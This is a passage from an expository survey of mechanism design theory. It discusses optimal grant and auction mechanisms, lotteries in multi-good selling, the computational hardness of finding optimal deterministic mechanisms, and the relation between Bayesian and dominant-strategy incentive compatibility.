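To check that nothing beats the lottery in the middle range, we give the neighbouring pairs AB, BC, DE and FG a weight of v/12 each, and CD, EF and GA a weight of 1/15 − v/12 each. The weight of every commitment is then the sum of the weights of its two pairs. The probabilities in a pair add up to at most 1, so no DIC mechanism can earn more than the total weight of the pairs, 1/5 + v/12. This argument requires every pair's weight to be nonnegative, which holds exactly when v is between 0 and 0.8.

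Agent 1 is the only candidate with A, C and E but never wins with B, D and F. (Other sets of three do equally well at these weights.) So agent 1 can go from sole candidate to juror even though the designer's view of agent 1's merits is unchanged. As in the three-commitment example, changing one peer value also alters the allocation at distant profiles, such as (1, 2, 2).

The probability of keeping B rises from 0 to 1/2 to 1 as v rises. In problems of this kind, raising the weight on a commitment never makes the designer keep it less often, because a mechanism that kept it less often would gain less from the increase and so could not do better than the old optimum.

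### Adding the same amount to every value

With two goods, the form of the best menu can change gradually as the distribution of values shifts. *Optimal Mechanism for Selling Two Goods* (Pavlov, 2011) again assumes additive values, here independent and uniform on [c, c + 1]. A higher c raises every possible value by the same amount.

- At c = 0, the best menu is the one described earlier, with one price for either good and a higher price for both.
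- For c between 0 and about 0.077, the cheaper offer also includes a chance β of getting the other good. This chance rises from 0 to 1 as c rises.
- From about 0.077 upwards, the seller offers only the pair, for (4c + 2√(c² + 3/2))/3.

At c = 0.04, Pavlov's equations give β ≈ 0.56, so the buyer can have one good for certain and a 56% chance of the other for about 0.79, or both for about 0.89. This menu earns only about 0.2% more than selling only the pair at its best price. Pavlov finds that, across the whole family, lotteries add at most about 0.13% to what the best deterministic menu earns.

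According to Pavlov, withholding part of the less valued good from some buyers lets the seller charge others more for the pair, but offering both goods at a lower price brings in more buyers. When c is well above zero, every buyer places a substantial value on the second good, so withholding it wastes more. Pavlov tentatively suggests that both considerations then favour selling the pair. At c = 1, the price is about 2.39 and about 92% of buyers accept.

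Unlike the rule in the ring, this menu changes form continuously. The lottery's chance starts at 0, and the lottery disappears when that chance reaches 1 and the two offers merge. Each value of c in between has a different best lottery. With a continuum of types, there are infinitely many extreme points, so the optimum can move through them continuously.

The pattern also depends on whether the buyer can use both goods or only one. If she can use only one, Pavlov finds that the seller needs no lottery for c up to 1 and charges the same price for either good. For c between 1 and about 1.372, the seller adds a cheaper lottery that is more likely to give her the good she prefers. Above that, the lottery gives each good with equal probability, and choosing the good costs 1/6 more. At c = 2, a random good costs about 2.12 and a chosen one about 2.28. These lotteries raise revenue by up to about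 1.2%. For a buyer who wants both goods, lotteries appear only at very low values of c.

### Adding more goods

Daskalakis and colleagues extend the analysis to n goods for a buyer who wants all of them, with independent values uniform on [c, c + 1]. For any n, selling only the full bundle is optimal once c is large enough. But for any fixed c, it stops being optimal once there are enough goods, so the threshold for c grows without limit as n increases.

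They prove the second result with the transformed measure, but we can also see it from prices. Suppose first that the bundle costs at most nc + 1. With many goods, hardly anyone values the bundle at less than this, so almost every buyer accepts. A small increase in the price then gains more from those who stay than it loses from those who leave, provided that

(n + 1)/n! + nc/(n − 1)! < 1.

So the best price for the bundle must be above nc + 1. At such a price, some buyers who value the first good at almost c + 1 buy nothing. The seller can offer them that good alone for c + 1 − ε. The share of new buyers is roughly proportional to ε. A bundle buyer switches only if she values the first good within ε of the maximum and gains less than ε from the bundle, so the share who switch is roughly proportional to ε². For small ε, the extra offer therefore raises revenue.

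The condition holds with four goods when c = 1 and with just seven when c = 100. In the second case, every value lies between 100 and 101, yet selling only the bundle is not optimal. Pricing the bundle at 700 still earns the seller 99.5% of the total value available, because the buyer always accepts and values the seven goods at 703.5 on average.

For a buyer who wants only one good, adding goods has the opposite effect. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) finds that charging the same price for every good is optimal if c is below a threshold. This threshold rises without limit as goods are added, so for any fixed c, the single price becomes optimal once there are enough goods.

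### Higher values, lower revenue

With one good, a seller's maximum revenue cannot fall when buyers value the good more. If she keeps her price, everyone who bought before still buys. With two goods, this argument fails because a buyer whose values rise may switch to a cheaper offer.

Suppose there are three kinds of buyer.

- 60% value the first good at 1 and the second at 0.
- 10% value the first good at 1 and the second at 2.
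- 30% value the first good at 2 and the second at 3.

The best menu offers the first good for 1, the second for 2, and both for 4. The buyer may choose only one offer, so she cannot put the pair together for 3. With ties going the seller's way, the three groups pay 1, 2 and 4, and expected revenue is

0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0.

If the middle group's value for the first good rises from 1 to 2, these buyers gain 1 from buying it at a price of 1 and nothing from buying the second good at 2. They therefore switch to the first good, and revenue falls to 1.9.

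No new menu makes up the loss. To sell the middle group the pair, the seller would have to cut its price to 3, and she would then collect 1 less from each buyer in the top group. Revenue would be 1.8. To stop the middle group from taking the first good at 1, she would have to raise its price or make it less likely to arrive, which costs more in sales to the largest group than it gains elsewhere. Let a be the first group's chance of getting the first good, and b the middle group's chance of getting the second. The constraints on lying imply that revenue is at most

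1.7 + 0.2a − 0.1b,

which is never more than 1.9.

The values in this example are correlated, but correlation is not essential. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Hart and Reny, who found two distributions of values for two goods. The first has independent values and stochastically dominates the second, which means it makes high values more likely. Yet the seller's best revenue is greater under the second.

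This cannot happen in the grant problem. If the agents become more valuable to the designer and the distribution of types stays the same, every DIC mechanism gives the designer at least as high a payoff as before, so the best one does too. In the seller's problem, the values that rise are also the buyer's types, which determine the offer the buyer takes.

### A buyer who can go elsewhere

Even with one good, the form of the best mechanism can depend on the distribution if different types have different alternatives. The buyer in the earlier example values the good at 3 with probability h and at 1 otherwise. If another shop sells it for 2, a buyer with value 3 can gain 1 there, so the seller must leave her at least that much.

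The seller can match the price of 2 and add a 50% chance of the good for 1/2. A buyer with value 1 is just willing to take the lottery. A buyer with value 3 would gain 1 from it, which is no more than she gains from buying the good for 2. The lottery therefore brings in money from low-value buyers without costing the seller anything from high-value ones. Its total revenue is

(1 − h)/2 + 2h = 1/2 + 3h/2.

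Once the lottery's chance of winning exceeds 50%, the seller has to lower her price of 2 to keep high-value buyers from choosing the lottery. Each additional unit of chance then brings in 1 more from each low-value buyer and costs her 2 from each high-value buyer. If h is below 1/3, she should raise the chance to 1, which is the same as posting a price of 1. If h is above 1/3, she should stop at 50%. The best mechanism therefore changes from a posted price to a menu with a lottery as h passes 1/3, whereas without the other shop only the posted price would change.

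In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe (2025) study this problem for a continuum of types. The buyer can always insist on any option from a default menu, which may include lotteries. The seller must give each type at least as much surplus as it would get from its favourite default option, and she can do so by supplying that option herself at its default price.

Augias and Uhe prove that if the buyer's virtual value never falls as her value rises, the best mechanism has a single cutoff, at the value where the virtual value is zero. Buyers below it take their default options, and buyers above it get the good with certainty. For example, suppose values are uniform on [0, 1] and the default menu offers the good with any probability q at a price of q²/2. A buyer with value t would choose q = t from this menu and gain t²/2. The cutoff is 1/2, the same as without a default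 menu, but the buyer at the cutoff must now gain 1/8, so the seller charges 3/8 for the good instead of 1/2.

If the virtual value decreases over some range, a single cutoff may not be enough. Augias and Uhe give an example in which the distribution has two peaks, one near 0.13 and a smaller one at 0.75. The best mechanism offers the same lottery to every type in a middle interval. Types just below or above this interval take their default options, and the highest types get the good for certain. The lottery's chance of winning is the average of the default chances over the interval. The lottery improves on the default menu only if that menu offers different options to types within the interval.

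Augias and Uhe compare the resulting complexity with that of selling several goods. In both settings the form of the best mechanism depends on the distribution, but in theirs the possible forms are much easier to describe. Every extreme mechanism in their model consists of default options, intervals of types with an averaged lottery, and at most one interval at the top that gets the good for certain. The seller knows this structure in advance but still has to find the intervals.

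### Knowing the distribution only roughly

A designer who assigns probabilities to several possible distributions should average them using those probabilities and choose the best mechanism for the average, because the expected payoff of any mechanism is linear in the weights and so depends only on their average. She may end up with a mechanism that she would not choose under any of the distributions separately. In the ring, suppose v is equally likely to be −0.2 or 1. If she knew v, she would use a deterministic mechanism in either case. But the average is 0.4, so the lottery is best. It earns 7/30 on average, compared with 1/5 from either kind of deterministic mechanism.

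If she knows only a range for v, she can use the cones to see which forms of mechanism could be optimal. If v is between 0.1 and 0.7, the lottery is best, so she doesn't need to know v more precisely. If v could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, she can't be sure which form is best, but choosing the wrong one lowers her payoff by at most 1/60, and the optimal payoff is at least 1/4.

More generally, suppose she chooses the best mechanism for the wrong weights. Her loss is at most the sum of the errors in the individual weights, because the error in each commitment's weight distorts the comparison between her mechanism and the true optimum by no more than the size of that error. So when her belief is nearly right, her payoff is nearly the best possible, even if the best mechanism looks completely different from hers.

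A seller has a similar guarantee if she is nearly right about probabilities. Suppose she misjudges the probability of any set of types by at most d, and every payment is between 0 and H. Then the expected revenue she calculates for any menu is within dH of the true figure, so the menu she chooses earns at most 2dH less than the best one. Being nearly right about values is not enough. A seller who is certain that a buyer's value is 1 will charge 1, and she earns nothing if the value is actually 0.99.

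A seller of two goods can determine the form of the best mechanism from rough knowledge of the distribution if she knows enough about its shape. If she is sure that the values are independent and uniform on [c, c + 1], and that c is at least 0.1, she should sell the goods only as a pair, and she needs the exact value of c only to set the price. If she knows only that c is between 0 and 0.05, she cannot tell how large a lottery to include, or whether to include one at all, though the lottery adds little revenue.

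## Does computational hardness show that no simple description exists?

Niemeyer and Preusser prove that finding the best deterministic mechanism in the grant problem is NP-hard, even for a designer who knows the distribution exactly. They take this as evidence that these mechanisms have no simple description. They argue that a simple description would lead to a fast method for finding the best mechanism, and no such method exists if P ≠ NP.

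P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP and so expect no such method. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would let us count the solutions to any problem in NP in polynomial time. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does.

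A simple description plausibly leads to a fast method when it has few parameters. Suppose three agents have ten types each, so that there are 300 possible commitments, and two parameters with 100 possible values each determine the best mechanism. A computer can then try all 10,000 combinations, adding up at most 300 weights for each. Without such a description, the deterministic mechanisms to consider include 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in which agents 2 and 3 are jurors and agent 1 is the only candidate.

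The best deterministic mechanism has a short, exact description, "a stable set of greatest weight in the feasibility graph", but this description gives no fast way to find the mechanism. Niemeyer and Preusser set it aside and ask whether there is a simpler economic description. Their argument therefore concerns descriptions that a designer could use to find the mechanism.

### A guest list as a grant problem

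To prove hardness, Niemeyer and Preusser start from a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-hard, which is finding the largest stable set in an arbitrary graph. One can think of a host who wants to invite as many people as possible without inviting any two who have quarrelled. (The host can always invite people who have quarrelled with nobody, so we can leave them out.)

The proof turns this into a grant problem with three agents. Agent 1 has one type for each quarrel, and agents 2 and 3 each have one type for each person. For a quarrel e between persons v and w, four commitments get a weight of 1:

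- agent 1 wins if agents 2 and 3 both report v;
- agent 3 wins if agent 1 reports e and agent 2 reports v;
- agent 2 wins if agent 1 reports e and agent 3 reports w;
- agent 1 wins if agents 2 and 3 both report w.

Each commitment conflicts only with its neighbours in the list. Keeping the top one represents inviting v, and keeping the bottom one represents inviting w. If the host invites at most one of them, the designer can also keep one of the two middle commitments. If the host invites both, the designer can keep neither middle commitment, and she would do just as well to drop the top or bottom commitment and keep the middle one next to it.

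The best deterministic mechanism therefore earns the number of quarrels plus the size of the largest possible guest list. If three people have all quarrelled with one another, it earns 3 + 1 = 4. A fast method for the grant problem would solve the host's problem for every set of quarrels. The grant problem is already hard with three agents, so the difficulty does not come from having many agents. It also remains NP-hard with k identical goods, at most one per agent, when k is at most n − 2.

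### One good and correlated values

A similar result holds for auctions. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Papadimitriou and Pierrakos, 2010) studies the sale of one good to bidders whose values may be correlated in any way. The auction must be deterministic and DIC, and it may never pay the bidders or charge a bidder more than her value.

Suppose the seller offers the good to bidder 1 at price x when bidder 2's value is y. The expected revenue from this offer is x times the probability that bidder 2's value is y and bidder 1's value is at least x. The seller must then give bidder 1 the good at every value from x upwards, so each offer covers a segment of type profiles. The seller looks for the set of non-crossing segments with the highest total expected revenue.

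In Myerson's correlated example, where each bidder values the good at 10 or 100, the seller should always charge 100. The two cases in which only one bidder has the high value each add 100 × 1/6 = 16⅔ to expected revenue. The case in which both have the high value adds 100 × 1/3 = 33⅓, for a total of 66⅔. Myerson's own auction earns 70, but it relies on side bets, which these auctions may not use.

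With two bidders, every conflict is between a commitment to bidder 1 and a commitment to bidder 2. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos use this fact to find the best auction in time that grows at most as the cube of the number of possible value pairs. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard with three bidders.

The proof starts from the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a logical formula, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y or z". Each variable becomes two groups of segments that cross each other, so the seller must choose between "true" and "false". Each clause becomes up to three segments that all cross one another. The seller can keep one of these only if at least one variable has a value that satisfies the clause, so the best auction's revenue determines the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied.

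The problem remains hard even if we accept slightly less revenue. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos show that guaranteeing more than 1999/2000 of the best deterministic revenue is NP-hard. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kyropoulou (2016), in *Limitations of deterministic auction design for correlated bidders*, lower this threshold to 63/64, or about 98.4%. An earlier version reached 57/58, but the published version gives a simpler proof with the slightly weaker bound.

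In *The Complexity of Optimal Auction Design*, Pierrakos (2013) draws a similar conclusion to Niemeyer and Preusser's, but more cautiously. He calls the hardness result a strong indication that no theorem as clean as Myerson's exists for correlated values, "if one is willing to interpret NP-completeness as a sign of mathematical poverty".

### Lotteries make the search easy

Both hardness results are about deterministic mechanisms. A designer who may use lotteries has an easier problem, although she has more mechanisms to choose from.

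In the grant problem with three agents and ten types each, a DIC mechanism consists of 300 probabilities, one for each commitment. The probabilities that apply at each of the 1,000 type profiles must add up to at most 1. The payoff is linear in the probabilities, so finding the best mechanism is a linear program with 300 nonnegative unknowns and 1,000 other constraints. For any fixed number of agents, the program's size grows polynomially with the number of types. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the best DIC mechanism is easy to compute even when the best deterministic one is not.

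In the quarrel example, a randomized mechanism can earn more than the best deterministic one. With three people who have all quarrelled with one another, the nine commitments of weight 1 form a ring. Keeping each with probability 1/2 earns 4.5, while the best deterministic mechanism earns 4. With ten people who have all quarrelled, there are 45 quarrels, and the payoffs are 50 with randomization and 46 without. The linear program quickly finds the 50, but subtracting the 45 quarrels from it gives 5, although the host can invite only one person.

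Dobzinski and colleagues show that the same approach works for auctions with correlated values. The unknowns are each bidder's chance of winning and expected payment at each profile, and the constraints are the DIC and participation inequalities. The program is larger because the auction must also be truthful at combinations of values that never occur together. With three bidders and 1,000 profiles that can occur, it has to cover up to three million profiles, but its size is still polynomial in the input.

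Restricting the seller to deterministic auctions therefore makes her problem harder and can reduce her revenue. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which every deterministic auction earns at most 13/14 as much as the best auction with lotteries, a much larger gap than the 0.1% in Dobzinski and colleagues' example. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) describes a similar pattern for several goods. A linear program efficiently finds the auction that earns the most on a sample of buyers' values, but this method no longer works if the auction's complexity must stay below a limit. So hardness can come from requiring a simple kind of mechanism.

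### Whether the deterministic mechanisms still matter

Niemeyer and Preusser argue that the complexity of deterministic mechanisms carries over to optimal mechanisms in general. Every deterministic mechanism is the only optimum for some distribution, so a complete description of the optimal mechanisms must include them all. A stochastic mechanism can also be deterministic at some profiles. For example, a juror's report might determine whether the designer runs a particular lottery or a deterministic mechanism among the other agents. Describing all such mechanisms requires describing every deterministic mechanism for those agents.

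This reply works against descriptions with few parameters. If such a description covered all the extreme points, a computer could go through them, discard those with lotteries and find the best deterministic mechanism. Theorem 5 of Niemeyer and Preusser implies that this is impossible if P ≠ NP. But counting shows the same without that assumption, since two parameters with 100 values each cannot distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ mechanisms.

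A simple rule can still be enough to choose from a large set of mechanisms. When agents 2 and 3 are jurors and agent 1 is the only candidate, the designer can choose from 2¹⁰⁰ mechanisms, but she only needs to check whether agent 1's peer value is positive at each pair of reports. Theorem 5 adds to the counting argument by showing that no comparably easy rule exists for choosing among all deterministic mechanisms.

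The NP-hardness of finding the best deterministic mechanism does not rule out an easy rule for finding the best mechanism when lotteries are allowed. If a deterministic mechanism is the only optimum for the designer's distribution, the linear program finds it. The hard cases are distributions for which some other DIC mechanism does at least as well as the best deterministic one. A designer who can use lotteries never has to solve the NP-hard problem, even though they can still choose any deterministic mechanism. The argument from hardness is therefore convincing for deterministic mechanisms but much weaker for optimal DIC mechanisms in general.

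### Many goods, lotteries included

Allowing lotteries does not remove the hardness of selling many goods optimally to one buyer. In *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013) consider a buyer with additive values, where the value of each good is independent of the others and can take only two levels. They prove that, under a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, no method can find and run an optimal auction in polynomial time for all such distributions. The theorem covers every auction format and every way of writing the auction down. Even if either all optimal mechanisms give a certain good to a buyer of a given type for certain or all of them never do, it is #P-hard to decide which is the case.

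One can construct distributions for which the best mechanism depends on how the sums of all subsets of a list of integers rank by size. Finding one subset's place in the ranking means counting how many subsets have smaller sums, and a list of 20 integers has more than a million subsets.

This result depends on how the input describes the distribution. With 20 goods, 60 numbers are enough to give each good's two possible values and the probability of the higher one. If the input instead listed each of the 1,048,576 types with its probability, the seller could solve a linear program in time polynomial in the list's length. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that the shorter input is the natural one here, because a method that must go through every type is already impractical.

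The shorter input also allows a fair comparison with Myerson's formula. An auction with 30 bidders, each with two possible values, has more than a billion type profiles, but Myerson's formula only requires the seller to compute virtual values from 30 separate distributions. The theorem implies that no equally practical formula can take the separate distributions of many goods and return the best mechanism. It does not explain why two goods are already difficult, because two goods with 100 possible values each give only 10,000 types, and the linear program is still manageable.

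The linear program for correlated bidders has the same limitation. Dobzinski and colleagues call their method efficient when the input lists every profile that can occur, but this list usually grows exponentially with the number of bidders. They therefore also study algorithms that can only query particular probabilities, such as the probability of one bidder's values given the others'. Niemeyer and Preusser avoid this issue by fixing the number of agents.

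### Long to find or long to write

A mechanism that is hard to find may still be short to write down. If three bidders each have ten possible values, a table with 1,000 entries can record who wins a deterministic auction at every profile. The payments then follow, as in Myerson's auction. Pierrakos notes that such a table always has polynomial size when the number of bidders is constant. The hardness in his three-bidder auctions therefore comes from choosing the entries.

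With many goods, even a fairly good auction can require a very long description. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* proves that for some distributions, a seller needs an auction whose complexity is exponential in the number of goods to get more than a share of order 1/log H of the best revenue, where H measures the range of possible values. But a general distribution over the values of many goods can itself be exponentially long to write down.

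### Computed but not understood

An optimum that a computer can find quickly may also lack a simple description. Pierrakos writes that the best deterministic auction for two correlated bidders is easy to compute but has "no obvious natural interpretation" of the kind Myerson's auction has. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos replace virtual values with the extra profit from also selling to a bidder at a given value. This quantity is never negative, need not rise with the value, and cannot be read as a bid in a modified second-price auction. The best auction may not even be ascending, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

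The grant problem with two types per agent is another example. A computer can find the best mechanism quickly because that mechanism is a matching on an n-dimensional cube. Yet Niemeyer and Preusser do not expect these matchings to have a simple description, and mathematicians know how many there are only for small n. Dobzinski and colleagues show how to compute the best correlated auction, but remark in the same paper that a simple characterisation probably does not exist.

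Hart and Nisan call this gap "conceptual complexity". In the earlier example where revenue falls as a buyer's values rise, solving a linear program would give the revenue before and after the rise, but someone would still have to work out why it fell.

A linear program does give each type profile a price for using the good, which is similar to a virtual value. In an optimal mechanism, the designer makes a commitment only if its weight equals the total price of the profiles it covers. The weights given earlier to neighbouring pairs in the ring of seven are such prices, and every commitment in the ring satisfies this equality.

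These prices are less useful than Myerson's virtual values because the price at one profile can depend on weights throughout the problem, whereas a virtual value depends only on one bidder's distribution. Every commitment in the ring also breaks even, so the designer cannot tell from any single comparison that she should keep each one with probability 1/2.

### Hard for some distributions

NP-hardness means that any fast method must fail on some inputs, but it does not show how common those inputs are. In Niemeyer and Preusser's proof, types stand for people and quarrels, and most commitments have no weight, a pattern nobody would expect in a real grant competition.

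Caragiannis and colleagues' proof relies on rare profiles, called blockers, in which one bidder has an extremely high value. This value must be high enough that the seller does best to charge it, even though that means not selling to the bidder at the ordinary profiles that differ from the blocker only in that bidder's value. If a blocker is a thousandth as likely as those profiles, the bidder's value in it must be about a thousand times higher. Hardness doesn't require such extreme values, though, since Papadimitriou and Pierrakos's proof of the weaker bound uses only values between 1 and 5.

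Some natural restrictions make a formula possible. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen showed in 2013 that a counterpart of Myerson's theorem holds for correlated values if the distribution is regular and affiliated. Affiliation roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. Daskalakis and colleagues mention that efficient methods exist for many goods when the goods are symmetric. With 20 goods that all have the same two-value distribution, only the number of goods with the high value matters, so the seller considers 21 cases instead of more than a million.

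Niemeyer and Preusser suggest looking for similar restrictions in the grant problem, but they warn that a restriction can make peer information useless. Suppose each agent knows only her own value to the designer, and exchanging any two agents leaves the joint distribution unchanged. If the good must go to someone, the designer should ignore all the reports and pick a winner at random.

### What each result rules out

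The results in the table depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP and the similar conjecture for counting problems. A "usable formula" is one a computer can apply quickly to any distribution of the kind described.

| Problem | Fast procedure | Usable formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best deterministic mechanism for three or more agents in the grant problem, or three correlated bidders | Impossible | Impossible |
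| Best mechanism with lotteries for a fixed number of agents or correlated bidders, from a full list of profiles | Linear program | None known beyond the program itself |
| Best auction for two correlated bidders, from a full list of profiles | Exists | None known with a natural interpretation |
| Best mechanism for one buyer and many goods, from each good's distribution | Impossible | Impossible |

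Computational hardness is less relevant to whether the optimal mechanism keeps the same form across distributions, because it rules out only forms that would let a computer find the optimum quickly. For two or more goods, Lahr and Niemeyer's theorem rules out much more, and it doesn't rely on any conjecture about computation.

The hardness results concern methods that must work for every distribution of some kind, so they do not rule out a short description of the best mechanism for one particular distribution. For example, the lottery in the ring of seven is the only optimal mechanism for its distribution, and a table with seven rows and a single probability describes it completely.

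## How much of the difficulty comes from requiring dominant strategies?

With one buyer, requiring dominant strategies adds no difficulty, because dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility are then the same condition. Selling two goods to one buyer can require lotteries and an infinite menu under either. With several agents, Bayesian incentive compatibility allows more mechanisms, so the best one might earn more or have a simpler form.

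### One number per agent

Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved that when one good is sold to bidders with independent values, every BIC auction has a DIC counterpart that gives each type of each bidder the same expected payoff. In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2013), Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extend this result to other decisions, such as public projects and trade, assuming that each agent's type is a single number, types are independent, and payoffs are linear. The counterpart also creates the same expected total surplus, so it brings in the same expected revenue.

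Suppose two bidders each have a low or a high value with equal probability. The table gives a bidder's chance of winning under a BIC rule and under its DIC counterpart.

| Own value | BIC rule, rival low | BIC rule, rival high | Average | DIC rule, any rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| High | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Under the first rule, a bidder with a high value wins more often on average than one with a low value, but less often when the rival's value is low, so no payments can make the rule DIC. The second rule gives each type its average chance of winning, whatever the rival reports.

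This shortcut does not always work. In a second-price auction, a bidder with the highest possible value wins almost every time, and the seller cannot promise that to two bidders at once. The general proof instead uses the feasible rule whose squared chances have the smallest average among all those with the same average chances. Suppose types are equally likely and, for some reports by the others, this rule lowers bidder 1's chance when her value rises from s to t. Her average chance does not fall, so her chance must rise from s to t for some other reports. At both sets of reports, the designer can mix a little of the outcome for t into the outcome for s, and vice versa, in amounts that leave every bidder's average chances unchanged. This brings bidder 1's chances closer together and so lowers the average of the squares, which contradicts the choice of rule. The chosen rule must therefore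 be monotone at every profile, which makes it DIC with suitable payments.

The two rules can still differ at particular profiles. In an example from Gershkov and colleagues, a regulator awards an innovation to the firm that would cut its costs more, but to neither firm if the gap is so large that the winner could drive out its rival. If the cost reductions are uniform on [0, 1] and the largest allowed gap is 1/4, the DIC counterpart gives each firm the innovation with probability equal to its cost reduction, capped at 1/4. Each firm is as well off on average as under the original rule, but the innovation may now go to a firm that is far ahead. The equivalence therefore helps a designer who cares about revenue or total surplus, but not necessarily one who cares who wins at each profile, as in the grant problem.

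It also fails if one bidder's information affects another's value. Suppose two bidders each have a signal of 1 or 10, equally likely and independent, and each values the good at her own signal plus twice the other's. When the signals differ, the bidder with the lower signal values the good more. The natural counterpart of DIC here is ex post incentive compatibility, which makes honesty best for each bidder whatever the signals are, provided the others are honest. The best such rule allocates the good by coin toss and creates an expected surplus of 16.5. The best BIC rule creates 16.875. It gives the good to the bidder with the lower signal three quarters of the time when the signals differ, and discourages false reports of 1 by withholding the good when both bidders report 1.

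### Several goods and several buyers

Andrew Yao derives exact formulas for two goods and n buyers in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*. Each buyer values each good at a with probability p and at a higher amount b otherwise, independently. The best DIC revenue is

2(1 − pⁿ)b + P₀·[2a − (1 − p²)(b − a)/p²]₊ + P₁·[a − (1 − p)(b − a)/(2p)]₊ + P₂·[a − (1 − p)(b − a)/p]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is the revenue from selling each good separately for b. The other terms are the extra revenue from selling goods that no buyer values at b:

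- P₀ = p²ⁿ is the probability that nobody values either good at b.
- P₁ = 2n·p²ⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) is the probability that nobody values one good at b and exactly one buyer values the other at b.
- P₂ = 2pⁿ(1 − pⁿ − n·pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)) is the probability that nobody values one good at b and at least two buyers value the other at b.

The best BIC revenue has the same formula, except that the last bracket becomes the same as the one before it.

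In the earlier example with a 2% gap, where two buyers value each good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, the optimal expected revenue is 25/8 under DIC and 51/16 under BIC. The difference arises when both buyers value the same good at 2 and the other at 1. The DIC auction sells each buyer a 50% chance of getting the good they value at 2, for a price of 1. The BIC auction sells each buyer a 50% chance of getting both goods, for a price of 1.50, which raises expected revenue by 1/8.

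This tempts a buyer with values (2, 2) to lie. She could gain 1/2 by claiming (1, 2) against a rival with values (1, 2), or by claiming (2, 1) against a rival with values (2, 1). A DIC auction would have to leave her 1/2 in both cases, which would cost the seller 1/8 and cancel the seller's gain. But she doesn't know which rival she faces, and each lie works against only one of them. The BIC auction therefore needs to leave her only 1/4 in each case, which it does by charging 3.75 for both goods instead of 4. This costs the seller 1/16, leaving a net gain of 1/16.

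The two optima are equal only when selling the goods separately is best, which here means that b is at least a(1 + p)/(1 − p). More generally, Zuo (2017) shows in *Generalizing Virtual Values to Multidimensional Auctions* that with several goods, DIC and BIC revenue are equal exactly when some optimal DIC auction gives each good to the buyer with the highest virtual value, using virtual values that do not depend on the other buyers' values. These virtual values come from solving a linear program, so they do not provide a closed formula.

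*An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014) proves that, for independent buyers, the best BIC revenue is at most nine times the best DIC revenue. But relaxing DIC doesn't make the problem much easier to describe. Yao's two formulas are almost equally long, and both cover only two goods with two-point values.

### Side bets on correlated values

When values are correlated, a seller can use what each bidder believes about the others. In Myerson's example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and each believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value. Myerson's side bets collect the full surplus of 70 but violate dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DIC). A different side bet collects the full surplus and satisfies DIC.

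The seller runs a second-price auction. A bidder with value 10 gains nothing from it, while a bidder with value 100 gains 90 if her rival is low, or 30 on average. The seller also pays each bidder 30 if the rival reports 10 and charges her 60 if the rival reports 100. A low bidder expects this bet to cost

2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 60 = 0,

and a high bidder expects it to cost

1/3 × (−30) + 2/3 × 60 = 30.

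The bet takes away exactly what each type expects to gain from the auction, so the seller collects 70. A bidder's own report does not affect her bet, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. But DIC usually comes with a stricter participation condition, that no honest agent ever regrets taking part. This rules out such bets, because a low bidder who faces a high rival pays 60 and gets nothing. With that condition, the seller earns at most 66⅔.

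Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, show when a seller can collect the full surplus under BIC and under DIC. The seller can do so under either requirement if no type's belief about the other agents is a weighted sum of the beliefs of that agent's other types, allowing negative weights. Kushnir (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, studies correlated types and shows that under this condition every BIC mechanism has a DIC counterpart with the same expected payoffs for every type and at least as much surplus. However, agents may regret taking part in the DIC mechanism. Without the condition, a BIC auction can collect the full surplus even when no DIC auction does, as an example in Cremer and McLean shows.

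The bets grow as the correlation weakens. If each bidder thinks her rival has the same value with probability 51%, the seller has to pay her about 1,080 when the rival reports 10 and charge her about 1,125 when the rival reports 100. The seller also needs to know these beliefs precisely. A low bidder who thinks the probability is 50% expects to lose about 22, so she won't take part.

*Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a result by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. Kushnir adds that it requires bidders not to collude and sellers not to compete. A bet also cannot separate two types that have different values but the same beliefs, because both expect it to cost the same. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that full extraction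 depends on which family of distributions one considers possible. Full extraction is the exception in families that include such types and contain all mixtures of their members. Kushnir also mentions a later result by Chen and Xiong that nearly full extraction is still typical in a topological sense.

### Allocation without money

Without payments, relaxing DIC to BIC can let the designer make use of the agents' reports. *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who must give a good to one of two agents, both of whom want it. DIC forces her to ignore both reports. Suppose each agent's type is 1 or −1, with equal probability and independently, and giving the good to agent 1 rather than agent 2 is worth 1 more to the designer if the types match and 1 less if they differ. Picking agent 1 exactly when the reports match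 earns her 1/2 more on average than always picking the same agent. This rule is BIC because each agent expects to win half the time whatever they report.

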